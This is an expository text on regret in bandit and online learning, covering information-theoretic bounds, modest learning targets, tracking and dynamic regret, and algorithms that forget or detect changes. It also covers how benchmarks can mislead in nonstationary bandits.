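Kumar and colleagues apply these bounds to a stream of zeros and ones. A hidden number $\theta$ sets the chance of a one at $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. The chance is 50% if $\theta$ is 0, 73% if $\theta$ is 1 and 27% if $\theta$ is −1. The prior for $\theta$ is a standard normal distribution. The agent always makes the best forecast its history allows, and only the comparator changes.

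Suppose first that the comparator knows $\theta$. A blurred version of $\theta$ is $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with variance $\varepsilon$, and its rate is at most $\frac12\ln(1+1/\varepsilon)$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/(2T)$ in the upper bound gives

$$\overline{\text{Regret}}(T)\le\frac{\ln(1+2T)+1}{2T}.$$

The limit on average regret is about 0.032 nats a step after 100 observations and 0.00055 after 10,000. The limit on total regret rises from 3.2 to 5.5 nats, so a hundred times as many observations add only 2.3 nats. The target has infinite entropy, but the agent quickly learns as much of the target as it can use.

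If the comparator has no privileged knowledge, regret is zero at every step, whether the data are easy or impossible to learn from.

Now suppose the comparator knows every future observation, so it forecasts each one with certainty and always earns 0. The agent can at best learn $\theta$, and even then it doesn't know whether the next observation will be a one. Its regret therefore starts at 0.69 and falls towards the average entropy of a single observation when $\theta$ is known, about 0.60 nats. (Kumar and colleagues give this limit as $\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+e^{-\theta})]$, about 0.81, but that is the average loss if every observation were a one.) After 10,000 observations the agent's average regret is still 0.60, even though the agent has no defect. Chance accounts for all but at most 0.00055 of that regret.

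A comparator between these extremes might be told only whether $\theta$ is above or below zero. This gives it 0.69 nats of privileged knowledge, so the agent's total regret against it never exceeds 0.69 nats. But the comparator, like the agent, has to learn the rest of $\theta$ from the history. If $\theta$ is 3, the agent predicts about as well as the comparator after a short run of ones, when neither has a good estimate of $\theta$, so low regret shows only that the agent has learned the sign.

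### Agents that have to act

An agent with two coins learns only about the one it tosses, so the regret it pays for each nat of information depends on how it chooses. Lu and colleagues measure this with the *information ratio*,

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected shortfall at step }t)^2}{\text{information gained about }\chi\text{ at step }t},$$

where the shortfall is relative to the target policy. An agent with a low ratio is getting its information cheaply.

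Suppose an agent knows that one of its two coins has bias 0.8 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. The learning target is the identity of the better coin. If the agent picks a coin at random for its first toss, it expects to lose 0.15 points. The coin it picked is equally likely to be either kind, so the toss provides 0.051 nats of information, the same as for the forecaster. The information ratio is 0.0225/0.051, or about 0.44.

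Lu and colleagues use the ratio to bound cumulative regret against the best possible policy for the environment $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\sqrt{\mathbb{I}(\chi;\mathcal{E})\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t}+\text{Regret}(T\mid\tilde\pi_\chi).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(\chi;\mathcal{E})$ is all the information about the target that the environment could provide. The last term is the regret of the target policy. It is zero if knowing the target is enough to act optimally, for example when the target is the identity of the better coin.

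For Thompson sampling with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the information ratio is at most $K/2$. The entropy of the best arm's identity is at most $\ln K$, so regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\ln K}$. With two coins, this bound is about 83 points over 10,000 tosses and 833 over a million. The bound holds for every prior over the coins, including those that make the coins very hard to tell apart, so it is much higher than what the agent would lose with biases of 0.8 and 0.5.

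By contrast, once the greedy agent is stuck on coin B, it loses 0.3 points a step and learns almost nothing more about whether coin A is better. Its ratio grows without limit, so the bound guarantees nothing. But a low immediate information gain isn't always bad. An agent walking down a corridor to read a sign gets no information until it arrives, so Lu and colleagues also define a version of the ratio that counts the information gained over several steps.

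The proof adds up the information gained at each step and relies on the total not exceeding what there was to learn at the start. This requires Lu and colleagues to assume that the agent's uncertainty about the target never grows. Without this assumption, the agent could learn something, lose it and learn it again any number of times, and the total would have no limit. On average, the assumption holds automatically if the agent remembers everything and the target never changes. It can fail if the agent has to forget or if the target's entropy grows with time. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bounds regret for targets with growing entropy, using the rate of growth.

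### Deliberately modest targets

A more detailed target can reduce one term of the bound, because it allows a better target policy, but it increases the other, because the agent has to learn more before it can follow that policy. Lu and colleagues therefore want a target that involves only modest information and whose policy has only modest regret. An agent that tries to learn everything about a complex environment may spend its whole life on irrelevant facts. Lu and colleagues call this the "curse of curiosity" and cite a "noisy TV" experiment, in which a curious agent kept attending to complicated but useless patterns and failed to learn what it needed.

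Suppose an agent has a million arms, whose average rewards are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a million steps to use them. The identity of the best arm has an entropy of 13.8 nats, and the Thompson sampling bound on regret is 2.6 points a step, which is useless because no agent can lose more than 1 point a step. Lu and colleagues instead target the first arm on the list whose average reward is within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.05, this target has an entropy of at most 4 nats. A version of Thompson sampling with this target has a regret of at most about 0.10 a step, half of which allows for the gap between the target arm and the best one. The bound doesn't get worse if there are a billion arms.

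The agent gains only because good arms are common. Lu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which one arm yields 1 point and the others yield nothing. Only the best arm is then within the tolerance, so the agent can't do better than trying them all.

A designer who knows little about the environment may not be able to tell these cases apart in advance. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent choose the target for itself. At every step, the agent looks for a way of choosing a target action that minimises

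$$\text{information needed to identify the action}+\beta\times\text{expected squared shortfall},$$

where the shortfall is relative to the best action. The designer sets only the number $\beta$. If it is close to zero, the agent settles for almost anything that is easy to learn, and as it increases, the target approaches the best action. Because the agent repeats the calculation as its beliefs change, its target can move even though the environment is stationary.

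Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, give the example of learning to play Go on a mobile phone. Learning to play perfectly would take so long that the designer might accept much weaker play in return for a far easier problem. Arumugam and Van Roy keep the target that the agent computes for itself. But Thompson sampling doesn't explore as efficiently as it could, so they replace it with a rule that chooses actions to minimize the information ratio.

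An agent that sets its own target shouldn't also set its own benchmark, because it could then bring its regret to zero by choosing a target that requires no information. *Deciding What to Learn* uses a modest target to guide exploration but still measures regret against the best action, so the analyst can see how much performance the agent has given up.

### Why stationary data have a natural target

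Each example so far has had a fixed hidden quantity to use as a target, such as a bias or a list of weights. For some kinds of data, a theorem guarantees that one exists. A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* if changing their order never changes their probability. For example, a forecaster who starts out thinking that every bias of a coin is equally likely gives heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads a probability of 1/12 each, so only the number of heads matters. The tosses are not independent, though, because after two heads this forecaster should raise the probability of another from 1/2 to 3/4.

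Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that if an infinite sequence of observations is exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability, there is a hidden quantity that, once known, makes the observations independent with the same distribution. For coin tosses, it is the long-run proportion of heads. An agent that assumes only exchangeability therefore has a fixed target, which it can estimate more and more closely from its own history. The sequence has to be infinite because the result can fail for finite ones. If someone draws both balls from a bag holding one red and one blue, without putting them back, either order is equally likely, but no hidden quantity makes the two draws independent with the same distribution, since the second must be whichever colour is left.

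Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to pairs of inputs and labels, such as photographs and the names of what they show. If the pairs are exchangeable and the distribution of inputs is known, the natural target is the unknown function that gives the probability of each label for each input. A weaker form of exchangeability also leads to an unknown Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities can serve as the target for an agent that acts. The theorem doesn't ensure that the target meets the other two conditions. Even an agent that knew the whole process might be unable to compute a good policy for it, just as an agent that knows the rules of chess might be unable to compute good moves.

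Daily electricity prices are not exchangeable. Someone forecasting tomorrow's price would give more weight to last week than to the same week ten years ago, and shuffling the record would destroy useful information. De Finetti's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the prices themselves. Kumar and colleagues argue that such environments usually have no obvious fixed target that is both learnable and sufficient for acting well.

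## Can the comparison agent move with a changing world?

When no fixed target is good enough, the comparator can change what it does as the world changes. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) gave several agents 10,000 choices among three arms. Arm 1 pays one point with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 3 pays with probability 0.4, except for 2,000 steps starting at step 3,000, when it pays with probability 0.9. Always playing arm 1 or always playing arm 3 earns 5,000 points on average. Playing arm 3 during those 2,000 steps and arm 1 the rest of the time earns 5,800 on average. An agent that always plays arm 1 therefore does as well as the best fixed arm, but averages 800 points less than a comparator that switches.

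UCB1 found arm 3 quickly when it improved, because it had seldom tried that arm and so gave it a large bonus. But after step 5,000 it took a very long time to go back to arm 1, because it averages over all past rewards. After 2,000 plays at 0.9, it takes another 8,000 plays at 0.4 to bring an arm's average down to 0.5.

The best fixed action can even be wrong at every step. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give the example of an agent that picks a number $x$ between −1 and 2. Its loss at each step is $x^2$ in the first half of the run and $x^2-2x$ in the second half. The right choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed choice is 1/2, and its average loss per step is 0.25 higher than that of switching from 0 to 1.

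### Comparators that can switch

In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth let the comparator switch a limited number of times. Their measure is now called *tracking regret*:

$$\max_{\substack{a_1,\dots,a_T\\ \text{at most }S\text{ switches}}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(A_t),$$

where $r_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would earn at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the agent's choice. If $S$ is 0, this is static regret. With the three arms, the comparator needs two switches to earn the full 5,800 points. An agent does well on this measure if it finds the right action for each long stretch, and it loses nothing by ignoring changes that would take more than $S$ switches to follow.

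Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed-Share method is for agents that see how well every action would have done. The agent keeps a weight for each action and raises the weights of those that do well. It then takes a small share of every weight and spreads it over the other actions. Without this sharing, an action that had done badly for 3,000 steps would have almost no weight left and could take thousands of steps to recover.

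Martin Zinkevich removed the limit on switching in 2003. In this setting, actions are points in a space, such as prices, and the comparator can follow any path $w_1,\dots,w_T$ through it. The guarantee depends on the path's length, $P=\sum_t\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert$. Zinkevich studied an agent that repeatedly moves its action a little in the direction that would have reduced its last loss. He proved that its regret is of order $\sqrt T(1+P)$. Wang, in *New Results on Universal Dynamic Regret Minimization for Learning and Control*, calls such a guarantee "universal" because it covers every path at once. For some losses with enough curvature, the agent's total loss is at most the loss of any path plus a term of order $T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$. The analyst can then pick the path with the lowest sum. A path that follows every fluctuation has a low loss but a large $P$, and in the worst case the bound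 grows linearly with $T$.

For bandits, the usual definition of *dynamic regret* is the one that Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\mu_t(a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(A_t)\right],$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ is the expected reward of arm $a$ at step $t$. As with the fixed coins, the comparator knows each arm's current chances but not what the arm is about to pay. The only way for an agent to keep this regret low is to play the arm that is best, or nearly best, at the moment.

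How low it can be depends on how much the world changes. One measure is $S$, the number of times the best arm changes. Another is the total variation,

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\lvert\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)\rvert,$$

and an upper limit on $V$ is a *variation budget*. With the three arms, $S$ is 2 and $V$ is 1, since arm 3 rises by 0.5 and later falls by 0.5. The same budget would allow an arm to drift by 0.0001 at every step.

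Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri took a different approach with *adaptive regret*, which keeps the fixed comparator but applies it to every interval of the run and reports the worst result:

$$\max_{1\le s\le e\le T}\left[\max_a\sum_{t=s}^{e}r_t(a)-\sum_{t=s}^{e}r_t(A_t)\right].$$

The agent that never leaves arm 1 has an adaptive regret of about 800, because of the interval in which arm 3 was good. To keep this measure low, an agent must do reasonably well in every period, because a good period doesn't make up for a bad one. But a bound of order $\sqrt T$ on every interval doesn't constrain the agent on intervals shorter than $\sqrt T$, where it can't lose more than that anyway. In 2015, Amit Daniely, Alon Gonen and Shai Shalev-Shwartz therefore proposed that the regret on each interval should be about the square root of that interval's length. They showed how to achieve this when the agent sees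 the result of every available action, and proved that it is impossible for bandits. A bandit agent can only keep its regret low by testing bad arms rarely, so it will miss a short period in which one of them is good.

Where a guarantee of this kind holds, it also limits tracking regret. A comparator with $S$ switches divides the run into $S+1$ stretches. If the stretches are equally long, the agent's regret is about $\sqrt{T/(S+1)}$ on each, which adds up to $\sqrt{(S+1)T}$. Unequal stretches give a smaller total.

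### How agents forget

An agent in a changing world has to discard old evidence, and the simplest way is a *sliding window*. Garivier and Moulines' version of UCB computes each arm's average and bonus from only the last $\tau$ steps. For their three arms, they used a window of about 1,200 steps. After arm 3 gets worse at step 5,000, its average falls to 0.5 within about 970 plays, compared with 8,000 plays for an agent that keeps all its evidence.

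A shorter window $\tau$ makes the agent retest bad arms more often, because the results that showed they were bad drop out sooner. This leads to about $T\log\tau/\tau$ wrong choices. A longer window keeps the agent relying on outdated results for up to $\tau$ steps after each change, which leads to as many as $\tau S$ wrong choices. The best $\tau$ is of order $\sqrt{T\log T/S}$, which gives a total of order $\sqrt{ST\log T}$.

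*Discounting* has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. At every step, the agent multiplies the weight of each earlier result by a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In the same experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.9975, so a result lost half its weight in about 280 steps. The discounted and sliding-window agents both adapted much faster than UCB1. They also tracked the better of two arms when one arm's chances rose and fell smoothly, but UCB1 did not.

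A third method is to *restart* the agent at regular intervals. Besbes and colleagues' algorithm for bandits, Rexp3, works as follows.

1. Choose a batch length $\Delta$ and a small exploration rate $\gamma$ (here a probability, unrelated to discounting). For three arms, 10,000 steps and a variation budget of 1, their formulas give batches of 691 steps and an exploration rate of about 0.053.
2. At the start of a batch, give each arm a weight of 1.
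3. At each step, pick an arm at random. With probability $\gamma$, all arms are equally likely, and otherwise each arm's chance is proportional to its weight.
4. Divide the reward by the probability with which the agent picked that arm. This makes up for the fact that it sees some arms less often than others.
5. Multiply the arm's weight by $e^{\gamma\hat x/K}$, where $\hat x$ is the result of the division and $K$ is the number of arms. If arm 1 pays a point on the first step, $\hat x$ is 3 and the chance of picking arm 1 again rises from 33.3% to 34.5%.
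6. At the end of the batch, discard all the weights and go back to step 2.

The agent in each batch is an ordinary one with low static regret. Write $G(\Delta)$ for that regret over $\Delta$ steps. Besbes and colleagues show, in the setting where the agent picks a point and pays a cost, that restarting gives a dynamic regret of at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{T}{\Delta}\right\rceil G(\Delta)+2\Delta V.$$

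The first term is the agent's regret against the best fixed action in each batch. The second is the difference in total reward between the moving comparator and that fixed action. An action that is best at some point in a batch can fall behind only because it gets worse or another gets better, so its disadvantage at any step is at most twice the variation in that batch. Each batch has at most $\Delta$ steps, so the second term is at most $2\Delta V$ when summed over all batches.

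The same reasoning works for bandits, where static regret in a batch is about $\sqrt{K\Delta}$, so the first term is about $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$. The two terms balance when $\Delta$ is about $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives a total regret of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If $V$ were 10 rather than 1 in the example above, the batches would shrink from 691 steps to about 150.

Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that upper-confidence agents with periodic restarts, sliding windows or discounting can all achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget. But someone has to choose the restart interval, window or discount, and the best choice depends on how much the world will change. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) also recovers the usual rate when the learner is told its budgets in advance. That learner restarts on a schedule,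 or never if the variation budget is zero.

### Detecting changes

An agent that doesn't know how often the world will change can look for evidence of changes and restart only when it finds some. Peter Auer and colleagues did this in 2018 with an algorithm called AdSwitch. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) adapts AdSwitch to react only to changes in which arm is best.

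Their algorithm, ArmSwitch, starts with every arm in a "good" set and mostly picks from that set at random. When the evidence shows an arm can't have been the best throughout the current episode, the algorithm moves it to a "bad" set. It still tests bad arms from time to time, in case one of them has become the best. Small improvements take longer to detect, so the algorithm schedules tests of different lengths, with the long ones less often. An improvement of 0.5 needs about 4 plays, while one of 1/16 needs about 256. Once the good set is empty, no arm has been best for the whole episode, so the best arm must have changed. The algorithm then starts again with every arm in the good set.

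ArmSwitch has regret of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, without needing $S$ as an input. Earlier guarantees either required $S$ in advance or depended on the number of times any arm's rewards changed, which can be much larger than $S$. If arm 2 in the example moved between 0.1 and 0.3 every hundred steps, there would be about a hundred more changes, but none would affect what the agent should do. Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe independently obtained a similar result.

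When an agent fails to detect one change, the next can be harder to detect. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) call this *endogenous confounding* in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*. They study an agent that predicts the average of a noisy signal, and its loss is the squared error. Suppose the average is 0 for a while, then 2 for equally long, and the agent misses the change. Its estimate, averaged over both periods, is now 1. If the signal's average then moves to 1, the new observations match that estimate, although the true average has just fallen by half.

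Their algorithm treats every point since its last restart as a possible change in the signal, and compares the averages before and after it. It restarts if the largest difference, adjusted for noise, exceeds a threshold that rises slowly with time. It doesn't try to catch every change, since small or brief ones add little regret. They prove that missing a change does only limited harm to later detection, because a change is missed only when the evidence for it is weak. On records of processor use from Amazon's cloud service, the algorithm had lower cumulative regret than a sliding window or discounting.

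Its regret is at most of order $(S+1)\log T$, and no algorithm can do better than order $(S+1)\log(T/(S+1))$. These rates are much lower than those for bandits because the agent doesn't have to explore and because small mistakes add very little squared error. The lower bound still grows in proportion to $T$ if $S$ does.

### What happens if the changes never stop

For bandits, the two main rates are $\sqrt{KTS}$ for a limited number of changes and $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for limited variation. Dividing by $T$ gives a regret per step of about

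$$\sqrt{\frac{KS}{T}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\left(\frac{KV}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Both expressions go to zero if $S$ or $V$ grows more slowly than $T$. With two arms and ten changes in total, the first is 0.045 after 10,000 steps and 0.0045 after a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if the best arm changes once every 1,000 steps throughout the run, there are ten changes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, and the first expression is 0.045 in both cases. With one change every ten steps, it is 0.45. For coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.5, an agent that always tossed the worse coin would lose only 0.3 per step, so the bound guarantees nothing.

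A longer run doesn't help when changes come at a constant rate, because the agent's window of usable evidence stays the same length. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a change rate of $r$, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of $2\sqrt{\ln(1/r)/r}$ steps. This is about 166 steps for one change per 1,000 steps and about 10 steps for one change per ten. When the number of changes is limited, the best window gets longer with $T$, so the agent's estimates keep improving.

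Besbes and colleagues measured how Rexp3's regret grew with the run length $T$ on two arms, averaging over 20,000 runs for each setting. They let the variation grow like $T^\beta$. They estimated that regret grew like $T^{0.70}$ when the variation was constant, $T^{0.92}$ at $\beta=0.5$ and $T^{1.00}$ at $\beta=0.9$, where longer runs no longer noticeably reduced the regret per round.

Better algorithms can't remove this limit. Besbes and colleagues prove this by dividing the run into batches of $\Delta$ steps and, for each batch, choosing one arm at random to have a slightly higher average reward than the others. Nothing the agent learns in one batch is useful in the next, so each batch is like a short stationary run. In the worst case, the better arm's advantage is about $1/\sqrt\Delta$, which is too small to detect reliably in $\Delta$ steps. The agent therefore loses about $\sqrt\Delta$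 points per batch, or $T/\sqrt\Delta$ in total. The shortest batches that a budget of $V$ allows are about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ steps long, so any agent's worst-case regret is at least of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which matches the upper bound for Rexp3. When $V$ is proportional to $T$, every agent's worst-case regret is linear in $T$.

Even two changes are expensive for an agent that expects none. Garivier and Moulines take a world in which nothing changes and compare it with versions in which a neglected arm becomes the best for a while. They prove that, for an agent that neither tests that arm too rarely nor too often,

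$$\text{regret with the changes}\ \ge\ \text{constant}\times\frac{T}{\text{regret without them}}.$$

UCB1 has regret of order $\log T$ when the reward distributions stay fixed, because it rarely tests bad arms. It can therefore miss a bad arm's improvement, so its regret can be of order $T/\log T$ when the distributions change. An agent can reduce its regret under change only by testing bad arms more often, which raises its regret when nothing changes. At best, the larger of the two regrets is of order $\sqrt T$.

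### How much news the world produces

Counting changes treats predictable and unpredictable ones alike. If two coins swap biases at every step in a regular pattern, then $S$ is about $T$, but an agent that knows the pattern and which coin started out better has nothing more to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, by Seungki Min and Daniel Russo, replaces the count with a measure of information. Let $A^*_t$ be the best action at step $t$. The *entropy rate* of the best-action sequence is

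$$\bar H_T=\frac{\mathbb{H}(A^*_1,\dots,A^*_T)}{T},$$

the average amount of new information per step that it takes to describe which action is best throughout the run. Min and Russo prove that an agent's dynamic regret per step is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma\bar H_T}$, where $\Gamma$ is the highest information ratio at any step. The proof follows the one for fixed targets, with the whole sequence of best actions in place of a single unknown quantity.

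If the best action never changes, the sequence of best actions contains at most $\ln K$ nats however long it is, so the entropy rate and the bound both go to zero. If there are two arms and the best one changes with probability 1/1,000 at each step, the entropy rate is about 0.0079 nats. An observer who could see which arm was best would have to send the agent that much information per step, forever, to keep it on the right arm. For Thompson sampling with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, $\Gamma$ is at most 1, so the long-run regret is at most 0.089 per step. With a change every ten steps on average, the entropy rate is 0.33 nats and the bound is 0.57. These bounds are higher than the 0.045 and 0.45 above because they include the logarithms.

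Min and Russo prove a lower bound of the same form as the upper bound for Thompson sampling. For any number of arms $K$ and any average time $\tau\ge K$ between changes of the best arm, they construct a bandit in which every agent's long-run regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{K/\tau}$ per step, so no agent can do much better in that bandit than the upper bound for Thompson sampling.

A lot of change doesn't affect which option is best. Min and Russo simulate a test of two versions of a website. Shocks that affect both versions make their results fluctuate sharply, while the difference between the versions changes slowly. In one run of 1,000 steps, the better version changed only five times. The speed of the shared shocks had almost no effect on the tested agents' regret, but the speed of changes specific to each version had a large effect. Similarly, if a news site has 25 slots and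 replaces each article at random times, the slots' click rates change a total of 25 times in an average article's lifetime, but the best slot changes only about twice.

Entropy can also overstate the difficulty. If two arms are almost equally good and keep overtaking each other, the sequence of best actions is full of information that is worth almost nothing. Min and Russo therefore let the comparator stay with its arm until it falls more than $D$ behind the best one. This costs the comparator at most $D$ a step, and the number of switches it makes is at most of order $V/D$. The agent's regret per step against the best arm is then at most about

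$$D+\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma V}{DT}},$$

apart from logarithms and a term that vanishes as $T$ grows. The best choice of $D$ gives $(\Gamma V/T)^{1/3}$, which is the rate for a variation budget again. Their version of $V$ counts only changes in how far each arm is behind the best, so it leaves out anything that moves all the arms together.

They also recommend a slower comparator for fast-changing worlds. Suppose each arm has a permanent average plus a part that changes almost completely from one step to the next. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps exploring to learn the changing part, which is useless by the time the agent knows it. A version that targets the arm with the best permanent average ignores that part and soon settles on an arm. Min and Russo prove that an agent can compete with any sequence of actions that has a low entropy rate, however erratic the world is.

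### When changes are rare enough

Dynamic regret works best when the agent has time to learn between changes. Suppose two coins have biases of 0.8 and 0.5 that swap every 1,000 tosses, and a good agent needs about 50 tosses to notice. It loses about 15 points after each swap, or 0.015 a toss. An agent that always tosses the same coin is wrong half the time and loses 0.15 a toss. Neither loss per toss shrinks to zero over time, but the second is ten times the first, so dynamic regret clearly separates the agent that learns from the one that doesn't. If the biases swap every ten tosses on average, at unpredictable times, even the best agent has too little evidence to follow them reliably, and its regret is much closer to 0.15 a toss.

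The original test, which requires regret per step to fall to zero, now works only if the changes become rarer as the run goes on, so that $S/T$ or $V/T$ goes to zero. If an agent's regret per step stays above zero under that condition, the agent is failing to use evidence that another agent could have used. If changes continue at a constant rate, some regret per step may be unavoidable, so the analyst has to compare the agent's regret with the lowest that any agent could achieve at that rate.

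## Why can regret make the best possible agent look bad?

An agent's dynamic regret can persist even when the world isn't changing in any way the agent could notice. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) show this in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* with an example that has two actions. Action 1 gives one point with probability 0.8. Action 2 gives one point with a hidden probability that is always either 0 or 1. This value is drawn at random at the start, and at every later step it is drawn again with probability $q$. The agent knows these rules but can learn the hidden value only by taking action 2.

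The comparator sees the hidden value. It takes action 2 when the value is 1, which is half the time, and action 1 otherwise, so it earns an average of 0.9 points a step. This average is the same for every $q$, because $q$ affects how long a value lasts but not how common it is.

The reward an agent can earn does depend on $q$. If $q$ is 1, the environment picks a new value at every step, and past results don't help predict the next one. For the agent, action 2 is then equivalent to a fair coin flip. The best agent always takes action 1, which earns 0.8 a step. Its dynamic regret stays at 0.1 a step forever, although it has nothing left to learn. As $q$ approaches 1, the best agent's regret approaches 0.1 a step.

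In this example, $q$ only has to be above 1/4 for the best agent to never try action 2, which gives it a regret of exactly 0.1 a step. The first time an agent tries action 2, it gives up 0.3 points on average. If action 2 pays, the agent can keep choosing it until it stops paying, which earns on average $0.4/q-1$ points more than action 1 would over those further steps. Half of all tries succeed, so a try is worth $0.5(0.4/q-1)-0.3=0.2/q-0.8$ points on average, which is positive only if $q$ is below 1/4.

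### When the benchmark is too low

Some researchers instead use *weak regret*, which compares the agent with a comparator that always takes the same action. The comparator knows every action's chances at the start and picks the one with the best long-run average. If $q$ is above zero, action 2 gives a reward half the time in the long run, whatever its first value was. The comparator therefore always takes action 1 and earns 0.8 per step.

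This benchmark is too low when $q$ is small, because action 2 then keeps each value long enough for an agent to exploit it. If $q$ is 0.01, for example, an agent can stay with action 2 as long as it gives a reward and, after a failure, take action 1 for 40 steps before trying again. This agent earns about 0.88 a step, practically the most any agent can, so its weak regret is about −0.08. The best agent's weak regret approaches −0.1 as $q$ approaches 0. An agent that always takes action 1 has a weak regret of zero, which looks like success, but it earns almost 0.1 points a step less than the best agent because it never learns anything about action 2.

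Liu and colleagues prove that both errors are general. Their theorem covers bandits in which the environment occasionally redraws each action's chance of paying, and bandits in which each action's mean reward drifts smoothly around a long-run average. Write $\theta_a$ for the mean reward of action $a$ at a given moment. The size of the error per step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a\theta_a\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[\theta_a],$$

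the average of the best current value minus the best of the averages. When the values last hardly any time, the dynamic benchmark is too high by this amount. When they last almost forever, the weak benchmark is too low by the same amount. In the example, the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. It can be much larger. With ten actions whose chances are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best chance at any moment averages 10/11, but each action averages only 1/2, so the gap is 0.41 a step.

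### Two descriptions of the same rewards

The problem comes from the idea of a changing reward distribution. When $q$ is 1, we can describe action 2 either as a new coin at every step, each of which always lands heads or always lands tails, or as one fair coin that never changes. Both descriptions give the same probability to every sequence of rewards, so no experiment could tell them apart. But the dynamic benchmark is 0.9 under the first description and 0.8 under the second. The usual definition calls a bandit non-stationary if its reward distributions change, so this bandit is both stationary and non-stationary, depending on the description.

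Under the first description, knowing action 2's current chance is the same as knowing the result of a fair toss before it lands. The benchmark is therefore 0.9, which is also what a comparator would earn if it could foresee every toss of two coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.5. In dynamic regret, the comparator normally knows the chances but not the outcomes. Here the distinction between chances and outcomes depends only on how the analyst writes the model.

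Liu and colleagues therefore define stationarity without mentioning reward distributions. Take any list of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and any two lists of distinct steps, $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and $t'_1,\dots,t'_n$. A bandit is *stationary* if

$$(R_{t_1,a_1},\dots,R_{t_n,a_n})\quad\text{and}\quad(R_{t'_1,a_1},\dots,R_{t'_n,a_n})$$

always have the same joint distribution, where $R_{t,a}$ is the reward that action $a$ would bring at step $t$. In other words, the probabilities of the rewards depend on which actions the agent takes but not on when it takes them.

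Suppose an agent tries action 2 twice, $k$ steps apart. The two results agree with probability $\frac12(1+(1-q)^k)$. This probability is 1/2 for every $k$ if $q$ is 1, and 1 for every $k$ if $q$ is 0, so the bandit is stationary in both cases. If $q$ is 0.5, the bandit is non-stationary because the probability depends on the time between tries, falling from 0.75 when they are one step apart to almost exactly 0.5 when they are ten steps apart.

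This definition is close to exchangeability, the condition in de Finetti's theorem, but it is adapted to a bandit agent, which sees only one action's reward at a time. Suppose each action's reward is decided by a fair coin toss. On odd steps each action has its own toss, and on even steps all the actions share one. Someone who saw all the rewards could tell odd steps from even ones, so the full record isn't exchangeable. An agent that sees only the reward of its own action couldn't tell them apart, so the bandit is stationary under the definition. Liu and colleagues prove that if every policy would have the same experience in two bandits, the definition classifies both as stationary or both as nonstationary.

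They also generalise the benchmark. The analyst chooses what the comparator sees before each step, and the comparator takes the action with the highest expected reward given that information. If it sees the current reward distributions, the result is dynamic regret. If it sees only past rewards, including those of actions that the agent didn't take, the benchmark no longer depends on how anyone describes the bandit. (For fixed coins, a comparator with a finite past would still have to learn the biases. To match the usual benchmark from the first step, Liu and colleagues extend the past back indefinitely.) These are the long-run averages per step for the example:

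| $q$ | Dynamic benchmark | Weak benchmark | Benchmark from past rewards | Best possible agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The benchmark from past rewards is exact when $q = 0$ or $q \ge 0.4$. For $q$ between 0 and 0.4, it is a little too high, because the comparator has access to action 2's results without having to take that action.

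### Learning things that won't last

The choice of target also affects how agents behave. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes an agent that tosses one of two coins at each step and earns one point for heads. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99, and the agent knows this. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. At each step, with probability 0.99, the second coin is replaced with a new one from the bag. Tossing the second coin reveals which kind it is, but it will probably be replaced by the next step. The best agent always tosses the first coin and earns an average of 0.99 points per step.

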